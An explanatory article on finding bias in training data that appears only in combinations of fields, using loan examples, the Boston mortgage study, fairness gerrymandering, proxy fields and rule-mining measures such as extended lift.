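# Detecting bias in training data that shows only in combinations of records

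## What is a pattern that no single record shows?

A machine-learning model learns to make predictions from past examples, called its training data. Banks, employers and public offices often have years of their own decisions to use as examples. If those decisions treated one group of people worse than another, a model trained on them will tend to do the same. The unequal treatment can be hard to find because it may not show in any single decision, only in rates calculated across many decisions.

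### Two hundred loan applications

Suppose a bank keeps a table of 200 loan applications, 100 from men and 100 from women, and that it approved 60 of the men and 40 of the women. Each row is a record of one application, and each column is a field, such as sex, age, savings or postcode. One field, the label, holds the bank's decision, which a model trained on the table has to predict. The women form a protected group, meaning people who share a trait, such as sex or ethnicity, for which the law restricts unequal treatment or people judge it wrong. Researchers sometimes apply the term to any group whose treatment is under study, whether or not a law protects it, as Romei and Ruggieri (2013) do in *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis*.

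An auditor who reads the 60 refusals of women one at a time will find nothing to object to. One applicant had too little savings to cover two months of payments, another had missed two credit card bills, and a third had changed jobs in the spring. A careful loan officer could defend each of these refusals, and the 40 refusals of men are much the same. Yet the bank refused women 1.5 times as often as men, and no single record shows this. If the men's records were removed, the pattern would disappear, even though the women's records would be unchanged. A pattern that exists only across several records is a joint pattern.

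Every refusal in a set of loan decisions can be reasonable even when the set as a whole is biased. *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Browne and colleagues, 1992) examined 3,062 applications for home loans made in the Boston area in 1990. Fewer than one borrower in five had a spotless application, and more than half of the applications exceeded at least one of the usual benchmarks for housing costs and debts relative to income. Lenders could overlook such a flaw if something else made up for it, such as a large down payment. They approved 97 per cent of Black and Hispanic applicants with unblemished files, but when files were imperfect, they seemed readier to overlook the flaws of white applicants. Most refusals therefore had some objective ground, and an examiner at one bank with a handful of minority applications could hardly have documented a bias. According to the paper, the bias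 becomes "apparent only when many applications are aggregated".

Chance alone will also produce gaps. If the bank in the example had assigned its 100 approvals at random among the 200 applicants, a gap of 20 percentage points or more between men and women, in either direction, would occur about 7 times in 1,000. This probability, 0.007, is the gap's p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one seen if there were no real pattern. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), writing for the American Statistical Association in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, warn against misreading it as the probability that chance produced the gap. The p-value also depends heavily on the number of records. With ten applications from each sex, and six men and four women approved, the rates would still be 60 and 40 per cent, but random assignment would produce a gap at least that large about two times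 in three.

### One field and two fields

The rates of 60 and 40 per cent are broken down by one field, sex. Adding a second field can divide the same totals in very different ways. The table below shows two invented banks with identical overall figures.

| Applicants | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|
| Either bank, all applicants | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Bank A, high savings | 48 of 60 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
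| Bank A, low savings | 12 of 40 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Bank B, under 50 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Bank B, 50 or over | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

At Bank A, men and women with the same level of savings had the same chance of a loan. The overall gap arose entirely because more of the men had high savings. Savings is a control here, a field that the analyst holds constant to compare like with like. Romei and Ruggieri describe a well-known real case of the same type, a 1975 study of university admissions by Bickel and colleagues. Women fared worse than men across the university as a whole, but the disproportion disappeared within individual departments, which made the admissions decisions.

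At Bank B, adding the second field shows a larger gap. The bank approved men and women under 50 at the same rate, but among applicants aged 50 or over it approved 60 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women. These 50 older women are a subgroup, meaning all the records that share a given combination of field values. Neither field alone shows how badly they did. The bank approved 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, and 60 of the 100 younger applicants and 40 of the 100 older ones. Older men and younger women did as well as younger men, but these single-field rates suggest that the bank was somewhat hard on women and older people in general. In larger tables, single-field rates can fail to show the problem at all. *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, by Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, describes a lender with no overall gap between men and women, at which older women still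 find it extremely difficult to get a car loan.

In actual lending data, financial and other relevant differences between applicants usually explain part of the gap in refusal rates, but not all of it. In the Boston sample, lenders refused 28.1 per cent of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10.3 per cent of white ones. The minority applicants had, on average, heavier debts and weaker credit histories. Munnell and colleagues estimated that if these applicants had had the same finances, jobs and properties as the white applicants, lenders would still have refused 17 per cent of them, against 11 per cent of white applicants. Accounting for these differences therefore reduced the gap from about 18 percentage points to 6.

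More recent figures show the same pattern. US lenders turned down 14.0 per cent of white, 20.1 per cent of Hispanic and 27.4 per cent of Black mortgage applicants in 2024, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Denial Rates and Homeownership Rates by Race Ethnicity Sex and National Origin* (2025). These raw rates combine loans for buying, repairing and improving a home. In *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial*, Garcia and Garriga (2026) studied only home purchases, using more than 30 million applications from 2018 to 2024. After adjusting for applicants' finances and choice of lender, they found that Black applicants were still 7.8 percentage points more likely to be refused than white applicants. The characteristics they could observe explained at most 41 per cent of the gap. The rest is not necessarily discrimination, since public mortgage records leave out credit scores, for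 example.

Controlling for a variable can also hide bias. In *Statistically Testing Training Data for Unwanted Error Patterns using Rule-Oriented Regression*, Rass and Dallinger (2025) built an artificial salary table in which pay rises with experience, which most people would accept. But the script that generated the data gave women less experience. Comparing only men and women with equal experience removes the part of the pay gap that comes from this difference, so the analyst misses the unfairness in the control variable itself.

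### How a model learns the gap

Fitting a model to the 200 loans means adjusting it until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. If the applicant's sex is the only input, the closest match is a 60 per cent chance of approval for a man and 40 per cent for a woman. The gap becomes part of the model even if nobody intends it. Ruggieri and colleagues warn that a model trained on historical decisions may turn old prejudices into general rules, perhaps so deep inside the model that its users never notice them.

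Deleting the sex field does not solve this. Suppose 80 of the women and 20 of the men work part-time, and the bank ignored working hours. The part-time group then has 44 approvals in 100 (32 women and 12 men) and the full-time group has 56 in 100, only because the two groups have different mixes of women and men. A model trained on working hours but not sex learns those two rates. On average it gives the women a 46 per cent chance and the men 54 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to about 7. Working hours act here as a proxy, a field that indicates membership of a protected group without stating it. A few more such fields would bring back more of the gap.

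The textbook proxy is the postcode. In an invented example from Ruggieri and colleagues, a lender's table has no field for race, but 80 per cent of the people in New York's 10451 area are Black. The lender puts 95 per cent of applicants from that area in its bad credit class, compared with 25 per cent for the city as a whole.

### Faulty records and faulty models

Some records are wrong by themselves. An applicant's age may be entered as 340, or a clerk may type a slur into a comments field. Rass and Dallinger mention someone who labels a large spreadsheet by hand and whose cursor jumps to another row, so that one record gets the label meant for another. An inspector can find and repair such faults one record at a time, if necessary by checking the original papers. Individually faulty records can also form a joint pattern, for example if slips of the cursor happened to turn approvals into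 refusals mainly for women. The harder case, discussed here, is one in which every record accurately describes a decision that looks acceptable.

Bias can also arise after a model is trained. If the bank uses the model that gives men a 60 per cent chance and women 40 per cent, and approves everyone whose predicted chance is above 50 per cent, it will approve every man and refuse every woman. The training data account for 20 percentage points of that 100-point gap, and the bank's choice of cut-off accounts for the other 80.

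A model can even produce a gap in approval rates where the training data has none. For example, the data might contain 950 men and 50 women, with 60 per cent of each group approved. The approved men are exactly those with high savings, while the approved women are those with long service in their jobs. Only 10 of the 50 women have high savings. A model limited to one field will use savings, because it correctly predicts the decision for all 950 men. The model will then approve 60 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women. Only a test of the finished model would reveal this problem, because the approval rates in the training data are equal.

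### "Bias" as a judgement

Here "bias" means an undesired pattern, not one of the word's technical senses in statistics. People have to judge whether a pattern is undesired, because this cannot be calculated from the records. Lenders refuse people without an income more often than people with one, and few object. Romei and Ruggieri give the example of a haulage firm that hires only people with a truck-driving licence. The firm will hire fewer women, but the law accepts this difference because the job requires the licence.

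Such judgements also change. In April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed from its lending rules every reference to an "effects test", the idea that a neutral-looking practice can amount to discrimination because of its results. The change was due to take effect on 21 July, and it was unclear whether the courts would agree with it, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The bureau argued that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act never permitted such tests. Brad Lipton, a former bureau official, called the rule an open invitation to discriminate, in Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*. The two sides could agree on every number in the same 200 loans and still disagree about whether the bank had done anything wrong.

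### Where the question came from

Economists were the first to study such patterns. Gary Becker proposed an economic theory of discrimination in 1957, and over the following decades researchers used regression to study pay, hiring and lending. Regression estimates how much each field contributes to an outcome while the others stay fixed. The researcher enters the accepted reasons for differences in the outcome, such as education and experience, adds a field for sex or race, and checks whether that field still contributes to the outcome.

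For a long time, the lending studies had too little data. Munnell and colleagues describe one from 1978, covering 4,776 applications in Miami, San Antonio and Toledo. It found that lenders refused Black and Hispanic applicants more often than comparable white ones, but its researchers had no credit histories and could not test whether these explained the difference. A 1975 US law required lenders to report where they made their loans, but they did not have to report each applicant's race, sex and income and the outcome of the application until the law was amended in 1989. The first such figures, for 1990, prompted the Boston study, for which the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston asked lenders for 38 further items on each application. Critics disputed its conclusions. In a reply three years later, also titled *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, the bank maintained that race still significantly affected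 the chance of refusal after accounting for economic factors.

A regression of this sort tests a suspicion the researcher already has. The analyst at Bank B would have to think of older women before she could check for bias against them, and a table with twenty fields has far more combinations than anyone can think of. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, proposed having a computer search past decisions for rules that disadvantage a protected group. They also showed that removing the sensitive fields is not enough to prevent discrimination when someone can combine the remaining fields with outside knowledge, such as a census. Their next paper, *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (2009), added significance tests and extended the search to models trained on biased decisions.

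Rass and Dallinger restated the problem in 2025 for training data in general. They contrast their method with the Wang-Mendel algorithm, an established way of extracting rules from data. That algorithm begins by writing one rule for each record, so it finds a pattern only where some record directly expresses it. Rass and Dallinger instead look for patterns that several records encode together but no single record would indicate, using a method that places rules inside a regression. One of their examples is an employer who avoids hiring women of an age at which they might become pregnant. Each rejected applicant may have some other weakness on file, and no single rejection needs to mention age.

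## Why do checks of single records and single fields miss it?

There are three common ways to clean a table before training a model on it. People can read all the records or a sample of them. They can filter the table by deleting records that break a rule, such as those with an impossible age. Or they can balance a field, for example by giving some records more weight until men and women have the same approval rate. All three catch real faults, but a joint pattern can survive them. Gaps in different subgroups may cancel out, a large total may dilute a small subgroup, other fields may reveal a deleted one, and there may be too many combinations to check.

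### Gaps that cancel out

Suppose a bank receives 400 applications, 100 from each of four subgroups, and approves them at these rates:

| Age | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| 50 or over | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| All ages | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The bank approves men and women equally often, and younger and older people equally often. An auditor who checked each field separately would find nothing wrong, although men under 50 get a loan more than twice as often as women under 50. This is an interaction, an effect of two fields together that differs from the sum of their separate effects. A model that can only add the separate effects of sex and age will predict 50 per cent for everybody, while one that can combine the fields will learn the approval rate for each of the four groups of sex and age.

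Kearns, Neel and colleagues (*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, 2017) call the problem "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In their example, a classifier (a model that sorts records into classes) accepts all Black men and all white women and nobody else. If Black men, Black women, white men and white women each make up a quarter of the population, the classifier accepts 50 per cent of men, of women, of Black people and of white people, but no Black women. Ruggieri and colleagues make the same point with the superstition that a black cat crossing your path brings bad luck, although cats, the colour black and crossing a path are not considered unlucky on their own.

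Kearns and colleagues measure bias across a chosen collection of subgroups. For each subgroup, they multiply its share of the population, α, by the difference between its acceptance rate and the overall rate, β. A classifier meets their standard if α × β is no larger than a chosen limit, γ, for every subgroup in the collection. The same calculation works for past decisions by loan officers. In the table above, women under 50 make up a quarter of the applicants and their approval rate is 20 points below average, so α × β is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. For women as a whole, it is 0.5 × 0 = 0. If the collection contained only men, women, younger people and older people, α × β would be 0 for every subgroup, and the bank would meet the standard even with γ set to 0.

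It takes a coincidence for biases to cancel exactly, but not for them to cancel partly. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which common methods for making models fairer often equalised the results for each trait but left large gaps between combinations of traits. Molina and Loiseau (2022) report in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* that, in earlier experiments, the worst gap for a single trait and the worst gap for a combination could be equal, correlated or unrelated, depending on the model and the data.

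Molina and Loiseau also worked out when the gap for a combination can be calculated from single-field gaps. If sex and age are unrelated among all applicants, and also unrelated among those approved, the ratios between approval rates multiply. For example, if women's approval rate is 80 per cent of men's, and older people's is 80 per cent of younger people's, then older women's rate is 64 per cent of younger men's, which is a larger gap than either field shows alone. The table of 400 applications fails the second condition, because 70 of the 100 approved applicants under 50 are men, compared with 30 of the 100 approved applicants aged 50 or over. Molina and Loiseau say that real data almost never meet their conditions.

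Reading the 200 refusals would not help much. A reviewer might find a few that the file does not justify, and a filter might remove a few with wrong entries. But if the faults are spread evenly over the four subgroups, the approval rates stay the same after the clean-up.

### Balancing one field at a time

Balancing by sex would not change the table of 400 applications at all, since men and women already have the same approval rate. In other tables it can make a visible gap harder to see. Bank B, from the earlier example, was harder only on women aged 50 or over. To balance its records by sex, an analyst counts each approved woman and each refused man as 1.25 records, and each refused woman and each approved man as 0.83. She can then calculate a second set of weights to balance the result by age. The approval rates change as follows:

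| Applicants | As recorded | Balanced by sex | Then balanced by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 50 | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Women under 50 | 60% | 69% | 60% |
| Men 50 or over | 60% | 50% | 61% |
| Women 50 or over | 20% | 27% | 37% |
| All men | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| All women | 40% | 50% | 49% |

After both steps, the two age groups have equal approval rates and the two sexes are about one point apart, so the balanced records pass the checks of age and sex that the original records would have failed. But older women still have the lowest rate, and the analyst's weights have created a new gap of 20 points between men and women under 50, whom the bank had treated alike. These differences cancel out when the records are grouped by age or sex alone.

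With only two fields, she could avoid this by balancing all four subgroups at once. Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, recommend handling traits together because weights chosen for a second trait can undo those chosen for the first. They tested 11 methods of reducing bias on five datasets, each with two protected traits, such as sex and race. Some methods changed the training data, while others changed the training process or the finished model's predictions. Correcting for one trait made the models less fair on the other in 57.5 per cent of cases on average, and in up to 88.3 per cent. When the methods handled both traits together, they still both widened the largest gap between subgroups and made the predictions less accurate in 18.4 per cent of cases on average.

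### Small subgroups in large totals

Suppose 1,000 people from an ethnic minority apply to a bank. One branch refuses 30 of its 50 minority applicants (60 per cent), and the other branches refuse 190 of their 950 (20 per cent). Overall, the bank refuses 22 per cent of minority applicants. If it also refuses 20 per cent of 1,000 other applicants, the overall gap is only 2 percentage points. Distributing the refusals at random would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten, so most auditors would ignore it. But if each minority applicant at the one branch had a 20 per cent chance of refusal, 30 or more refusals there would occur less than once in a billion times.

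The branch may refuse all its applicants that often. To find out, the auditor has to compare the branch's minority applicants with its other applicants, not with the bank's average. Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, build this comparison into their search method, which looks for parts of a protected group that fare worse than the corresponding people outside it, such as Black women compared with other women. They call a bias "contextual" if it appears only in certain situations, such as applications to one branch, and "intersectional" if it affects people who belong to two or more protected groups.

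A reviewer who reads 100 of the 1,000 minority files, chosen at random, will see about five from the branch. Three of those will be refusals, among about 22 refusals in all, and she has no reason to sort them by branch. Filtering may even remove the evidence, because analysts sometimes drop categories with too few records to give reliable rates, and this could exclude the whole branch. The model would then not learn the branch's habits, but analysts would not discover them. Balancing by ethnicity equalises the overall refusal rates of minority and other applicants at 21 per cent, but it hardly changes the rate for minority applicants at the branch, which falls from 60 to 59 per cent. At the other branches, where there was no gap to correct, their rate falls from 20 to 19 per cent.

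Researchers disagree about how much such a small subgroup should count. Kearns and colleagues multiply each gap by the subgroup's size, which makes the branch look minor. Its minority applicants are 2.5 per cent of all 2,000 applicants, and their refusal rate is 39 points above the overall 21 per cent, so α × β is about 0.01. For women under 50 in the table of 400, it was 0.05, although their gap was about half as large. Kearns and colleagues defend this weighting by arguing that nobody can reliably estimate rates for tiny subgroups. They also point out that one can always define a subgroup afterwards as exactly the people a model got wrong, so any imperfect model would fail a requirement of equal rates in every conceivable subgroup.

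Molina and Loiseau object that the weighting permits severe unfairness to very small minorities. Their main measure uses the largest gap regardless of the subgroup's size, although they also propose a softer version in which a small share of people may face a larger gap. The objection matters to an auditor looking for hidden patterns because a list of subgroups ranked by α × β would put the branch near the bottom. She can avoid this by recording each subgroup's size and gap separately.

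### Fields that reveal a deleted one

Deleting the protected field leaves its proxies in the table, as in the earlier example of part-time work. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari, 2026) measured how much the other fields reveal about sex in the records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers. The study trained models to guess each customer's sex and scored the guesses by AUC, which here is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen woman a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man. An AUC of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The highest AUC was 0.65. Age and marital status helped most, but models given only financial fields, such as the credit limit and the latest bill, still did better than chance.

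Other tables reveal more about the protected trait. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained models on five tables, withholding the protected trait (sex, race or the racial make-up of a community). They then tried to recover the trait from the numbers each model computes internally while making a prediction. The AUC was 0.93 for Adult, a widely used table of US census records, and 0.79 for a table of US communities. It was 0.77 for Dutch records, 0.68 for US criminal defendants and 0.63 for the Taiwanese credit data. In these tables, the researchers had deleted half of the positive examples from the group with fewer of them, which may have made the trait easier to recover.

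Sometimes a single field is enough to predict one that has been removed. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) removed sex from census data, but a field recording whether a person had given birth in the past 12 months still predicted it well. The relationship field in the Adult table includes the values "Husband" and "Wife".

In a search for proxies, measures that average over all records can overlook such fields. Sharma (2026), of the US lender Upstart, demonstrated this with artificial data in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. Sharma created a yes-or-no field with the value "yes" in 1 per cent of records. About 92 per cent of those records belonged to a group that made up only 20 per cent of the table, so a "yes" was strong evidence of membership. But the field's AUC was 0.51, hardly better than guessing, because the field revealed nothing about most people, and averaging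 over them again diluted the signal.

Sharma's own test therefore looks at the most revealing value of each field. It flags the field if the group's share among records with that value reaches a threshold T:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all records. B, which the analyst chooses, is how many times more common the value must be among members of the group than among other people. With B set to 19, the threshold is 83 per cent for a group that makes up 20 per cent of the table, but 37 per cent for one that makes up 3 per cent. A fixed threshold of 83 per cent would require much stronger evidence for the smaller group.

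The test still examines one field at a time, so it can miss what Sharma calls complex proxies, which are sets of fields that reveal a group only in combination. Suppose women make up 70 per cent of part-time day workers and full-time night workers, but 30 per cent of full-time day workers and part-time night workers. If the four groups are the same size, the differences cancel out, as they did with the approval rates, and women make up half of every category of hours and every shift. Neither field alone then helps to predict a worker's sex, but a prediction using both would be right 70 per cent of the time.

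Recovering a protected trait from a table does not by itself show that the table is biased, because, as Parikh and colleagues argue, fields that matter for the prediction may differ between groups. Navya and colleagues concluded, less convincingly, that the standard fairness checks had missed a hidden bias when their credit models passed with nearly equal outcomes for men and women. An AUC of 0.65 for predicting sex means that a model could treat men and women differently without being given their sex, but finding out whether it does requires examining its decisions.

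Deleting every field that carries a trace of the trait would discard a lot of useful information. Legal scholars call such traces "redundant encodings", according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), and the fields that contain them are often relevant to the decision as well. The loss in accuracy from removing one field can be small. In Californian census data, Sharma found that very low education was a weak proxy for one racial category, and removing education lowered the AUC of a model predicting income from 0.896 to 0.887. The loss grows when many fields are removed. Parikh and colleagues instead tried to erase the trait from the models' internal numbers. On the Dutch records, this cut the gap in positive predictions between the groups from 30 percentage points to 1, but the gap in error rates rose from 5 points to 31.

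Balancing sometimes works better than deletion. In the example of part-time work, the bank treated all women equally badly and ignored working hours. If an analyst weights those 200 records so that men and women have the same approval rate, part-time and full-time applicants also end up with equal rates, and a model can no longer learn anything from the proxy. But she can only calculate the weights if she still has the sex field. Lenders often have no record of traits such as race and must estimate them, for example from surnames and addresses. Sharma notes that such estimates pull the rates towards the average, so a proxy looks weaker than it is.

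### A million subgroups

Checking every combination by hand is impractical even for a table with ten fields and three possible values per field. To define a subgroup, an auditor picks one value for each field or leaves the field open, which gives 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations. Excluding the one that leaves every field open and so describes the whole table, 1,048,575 subgroups remain. Inspecting them at one minute each, 40 hours a week, would take her more than eight years. If she also wants subgroups that combine values of a field, such as everyone who is either under 30 or over 60, each field has seven options and the total exceeds 282 million.

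A computer can calculate approval rates for a million subgroups quickly, but each additional field multiplies the number of subgroups by four, so twenty fields give about 1.1 trillion. Kearns and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions about what computers can do, no method can quickly find the unfairly treated subgroups in every possible table as the number of fields grows. Ordinary machine-learning methods may still do well on real tables, because the proof concerns the worst case.

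Most of the subgroups are also too small to give a reliable refusal rate. If the table has 10,000 records, spread evenly over all combinations of values, a subgroup that fixes one field has about 3,333 records, one that fixes four has about 123, and one that fixes seven has only four or five. Of the million subgroups, 78 per cent fix seven fields or more. Even if the bank refuses everyone with the same probability of 20 per cent, it will refuse three or more out of five applicants about 6 times in 100, so tens of thousands of subgroups will have alarming refusal rates without any bias. In real tables the records are less evenly spread, and many combinations do not occur at all.

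How much small subgroups matter depends on the measure of unfairness. Kearns and colleagues multiply each gap by the subgroup's size, so an error in a tiny subgroup hardly counts. They calculate that the number of records needed to estimate all the rates therefore grows only in proportion to the number of protected traits, although each yes-or-no trait doubles the number of subgroups. Molina and Loiseau look for the largest gap regardless of subgroup size, so they need enough records in every subgroup. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 full combinations, and at least one of them will probably have few records or none.

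The auditor could check only subgroups that fix at most two of the ten fields. There are only 435 of these, and they average more than a thousand records each if the values are evenly spread. She would find the older women at Bank B and the minority applicants at the harsh branch. But if the branch were harsh only towards minority applicants who wanted a car loan, the pattern would involve three fields, and she could miss it.

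## How does a search over rules find such patterns?

An auditor can search combinations of more than two fields if she sets a minimum number of records for each combination. A computer can then list every combination of values that meets this minimum, whether it involves two fields or six, and check which ones go with unusually many refusals in a protected group. Pedreschi and colleagues proposed this search in 2008, and Ruggieri and colleagues extended it in 2010. Each pattern is written as a rule, such as "if the applicant is a woman aged 50 or over, then the bank refuses the loan". Few such rules hold without exception, so the search measures how often each one holds, and for whom.

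### From a list of traits to a flagged rule

The analyst first lists the traits for which people might suffer discrimination, such as being female or being 50 or over. She can also list a combination without listing its parts, such as belonging to an ethnic minority and living in a poor neighbourhood. If two traits are on the list, their combination is on it too. She has to divide fields such as age and income into ranges, because the search only handles categories.

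The computer then looks for all combinations of field values, including the label, that occur in at least a certain share of the records, called the minimum support. This is feasible because adding a condition can never increase the number of matching records. If 80 applicants are older women who want a car loan, at most 80 applicants can meet those conditions and also work part-time. Once a combination falls below the minimum, the computer can skip every longer combination that contains it. Suppose the minimum is 100 records in the earlier table, which has 10,000 records, ten fields and 1,048,575 subgroups. If the values are evenly spread, subgroups that fix four fields qualify, with about 123 records each, but those that fix five have only about 41. The computer has to count at most 82,000 subgroups and can skip the other 967,000.

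Each surviving combination that includes a label becomes a rule. Its confidence is the share of records meeting the condition that also have the label. The computer splits the condition into two parts: A contains the listed traits, and B contains everything else, which Ruggieri and colleagues call the context. It then compares the rule's confidence with that of the same rule without A:

extended lift = conf(A, B → C) / conf(B → C)

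Here C is the label, such as "loan refused". The analyst chooses a threshold α, and the computer flags a rule as "α-discriminatory" if its extended lift reaches α. Rules below the threshold are "α-protective".

In an example from Ruggieri and colleagues, a lender gives a bad credit rating to 25 per cent of all New Yorkers and 75 per cent of Black New Yorkers. Here A is being Black, B is living in New York and C is getting the bad rating. The extended lift is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, so a search with α set to 3 flags the rule.

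The same calculation can find the older women at Bank B, which refused 40 of the 50 who applied. If only sex is on the analyst's list, being 50 or over is part of the context. Bank B refused 60 of its 100 older applicants, so the extended lift is 0.80 / 0.60 = 1.33. If age is also on the list, both traits belong to A and the context is empty. The search then compares older women with all 200 applicants, half of whom the bank refused, so the extended lift is 0.80 / 0.50 = 1.6. With α set to 1.5, the search flags older women only in the second case. The list therefore affects both which groups the search examines and whom it compares them with.

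The minimum support matters just as much. At the harsh branch in the earlier example, the 30 refused minority applicants were 1.5 per cent of the 2,000 records. A search with a minimum support of 1 per cent would find them, but a minimum of 2 per cent would exclude them.

### Good ratings and bad ratings

When a label has only two values, the lift for one value can look harmless while the lift for the other is large. Ruggieri and colleagues show this with the German credit data, a public table of 1,000 bank customers with a good or bad credit rating. Among customers who wanted to buy a used car and had no checking account, 96.3 per cent had a good rating, compared with 84.6 per cent of the women in this context who were not single. The extended lift for "good" is 0.88, which suggests a small disadvantage. But 15.4 per cent of these women had a bad rating, compared with 3.7 per cent of everyone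 in the context, so the extended lift for "bad" is 4.15.

There were only 13 such women, 11 with a good rating and two with a bad one. The rule for "bad" therefore has a support of 0.2 per cent, so a search with a minimum of 1 per cent never extracts it. The rule for "good" just passes at 1.1 per cent.

The missing lift can be calculated from the rule that the search did extract, because the confidences for the two labels add up to 1. If the full rule has confidence γ and the rule without the protected trait has confidence δ, the lift for the opposite label is (1 − γ) / (1 − δ). Ruggieri and colleagues' stronger test compares the larger of γ / δ and (1 − γ) / (1 − δ) with α. With α at 3, it flags the used-car customers. But it also lets in patterns that rest on very few people, which the minimum support was supposed to keep out.

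### When the protected trait is missing

If a table has no field for race, the search can only extract rules about other fields. In the earlier postcode example, the lender gives a bad rating to 95 per cent of applicants from New York's 10451 area. According to a census, 80 per cent of the people there are Black. Ruggieri and colleagues show what an analyst can conclude from these two figures.

Among 100 applicants from the area, 95 have a bad rating and five do not. If the census figure also holds for applicants, 80 of them are Black. Even if all five applicants without a bad rating are Black, the other 75 Black applicants must have one. The lender has therefore given a bad rating to at least 75 out of 80, or 94 per cent:

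(0.95 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.9375

The rate for the whole city is 25 per cent, so the extended lift is at least 0.9375 / 0.25 = 3.75.

This is a special case of a theorem in the same paper. Let D be the value that the table does contain, here the postcode, and let γ be the confidence of the rule that uses it. The analyst also needs two facts from outside the table: at least a share β₂ of the people with D belong to the protected group A, and at least a share β₁ of the people in A have D. Then:

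conf(A, B → C) ≥ (β₁ / β₂) × (β₂ + γ − 1)

The second bracket is the smallest possible share of the area's applicants who are both in the group and badly rated. The factor β₁ / β₂ converts it into a share of the group. In the example, A is "Black and living in 10451". Everyone in A lives in the area, so β₁ is 1. With β₂ = 0.80 and γ = 0.95, the theorem also gives 0.9375.

The result does not extend to Black New Yorkers in general. If 10 per cent of them lived in the area, β₁ would be 0.10, and the theorem would guarantee only that at least 9 per cent of them had a bad rating, which is below the city's average. The result also does not show that the lender treated Black applicants worse than their neighbours. By the same reasoning, at least 15 of the 20 other applicants from the area have a bad rating too. The disadvantage is relative to the rest of the city, and the result does not explain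 why the lender avoids the area.

A census counts residents, and Black people's share of applicants could differ from their share of residents. But even if only half the applicants from the area were Black, at least 90 per cent of those Black applicants would have a bad rating.

Other inferences are more fragile. Ruggieri and colleagues tested the theorem by removing the protected fields from the German credit data and later checking the results against them. One context consisted of customers with a critical credit history, low savings, no checking account and nearly three years or more at their current address. Only 2.7 per cent of them had a bad rating, compared with 16.7 per cent of those aged 30 or under. If an analyst knows that at least 95 per cent of these young customers are women who are not single, and that at least 70 per cent of such women in the context are young, the theorem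 guarantees an extended lift of at least 3.19 for these women, close to the true value of 3.37. If the analyst can be sure of only 90 per cent instead of 95, the guaranteed lift falls to 1.93.

Few analysts would have such detailed knowledge. In the test, the researchers took the outside facts from the full table, which gave them millions of perfectly accurate ones. With a minimum support of 0.3 per cent, they could infer 390 rules that reached a lift of 4 under the stronger test. When they allowed only outside facts with up to three conditions, which are closer to what a census might provide, the best rules they could infer were two with a lift of 2.45.

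A simpler calculation works if the table has rules about people outside the protected group. In another context from the German data, 90 per cent of all customers had a good rating, compared with 100 per cent of those who were not foreign workers. If half the customers were foreign workers, 80 per cent of the foreign workers must have had a good rating, since 80 and 100 average to 90. The other 20 per cent had a bad rating, which is twice the rate for all customers in that context.

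### A thousand customers and millions of rules

For their main experiment on the German credit data, Ruggieri and colleagues listed four groups: women who were not single, people over 52, foreign workers, and non-residents who were unemployed or unskilled. They ran the search at three minimum support levels on an ordinary PC with a 2.4 GHz processor and 4 GB of memory.

| Minimum support | Frequent combinations | Rules with a listed trait | Rules without one | Time to extract rules | Time to check lifts |
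|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (10 records) | 6.6 million | 1.45 million | 1.27 million | 38 s | 13.5 s |
| 0.5% (5 records) | 26.8 million | 6.4 million | 5.3 million | 163 s | 55 s |
| 0.3% (3 records) | 79.0 million | 20.0 million | 15.9 million | 519 s | 165 s |

Computing time was clearly not the obstacle, even though the times leave out the first step of finding the frequent combinations, which the researchers did with existing software.

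The 1.45 million rules with a listed trait are only candidates, because they include every rule that mentions one of the four traits, whatever its lift and whether its label is "good" or "bad". They also overlap heavily. Each rule holds for at least ten of the 1,000 customers, so the average customer's record supports at least 14,500 rules. Many of these rules must describe nearly the same people in slightly different ways.

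The paper prints a few of the rules that lead to a bad rating:

| Group | Context | Bad ratings in group | Bad ratings in context | Extended lift | Supporting records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not single | Savings unknown | 27% | 18% | 1.52 | 13 |
| Women, not single | Skilled, one to four years in job, own real estate | 48% | 20% | 2.39 | 11 |
| People over 52 | One to four years in job, two existing loans | 100% | 28% | 3.60 | 5 |
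| Women over 52, not single | Buying a used car | 100% | 17% | 6.06 | 3 |

With α at 3, the search flags only the last two rules, which are based on five and three people. Lowering the minimum support produces more rules and higher lifts, including a ninefold lift based on two people. The German credit data also contain miscoded fields, so these rules are more useful as examples of the method than as evidence about the bank.

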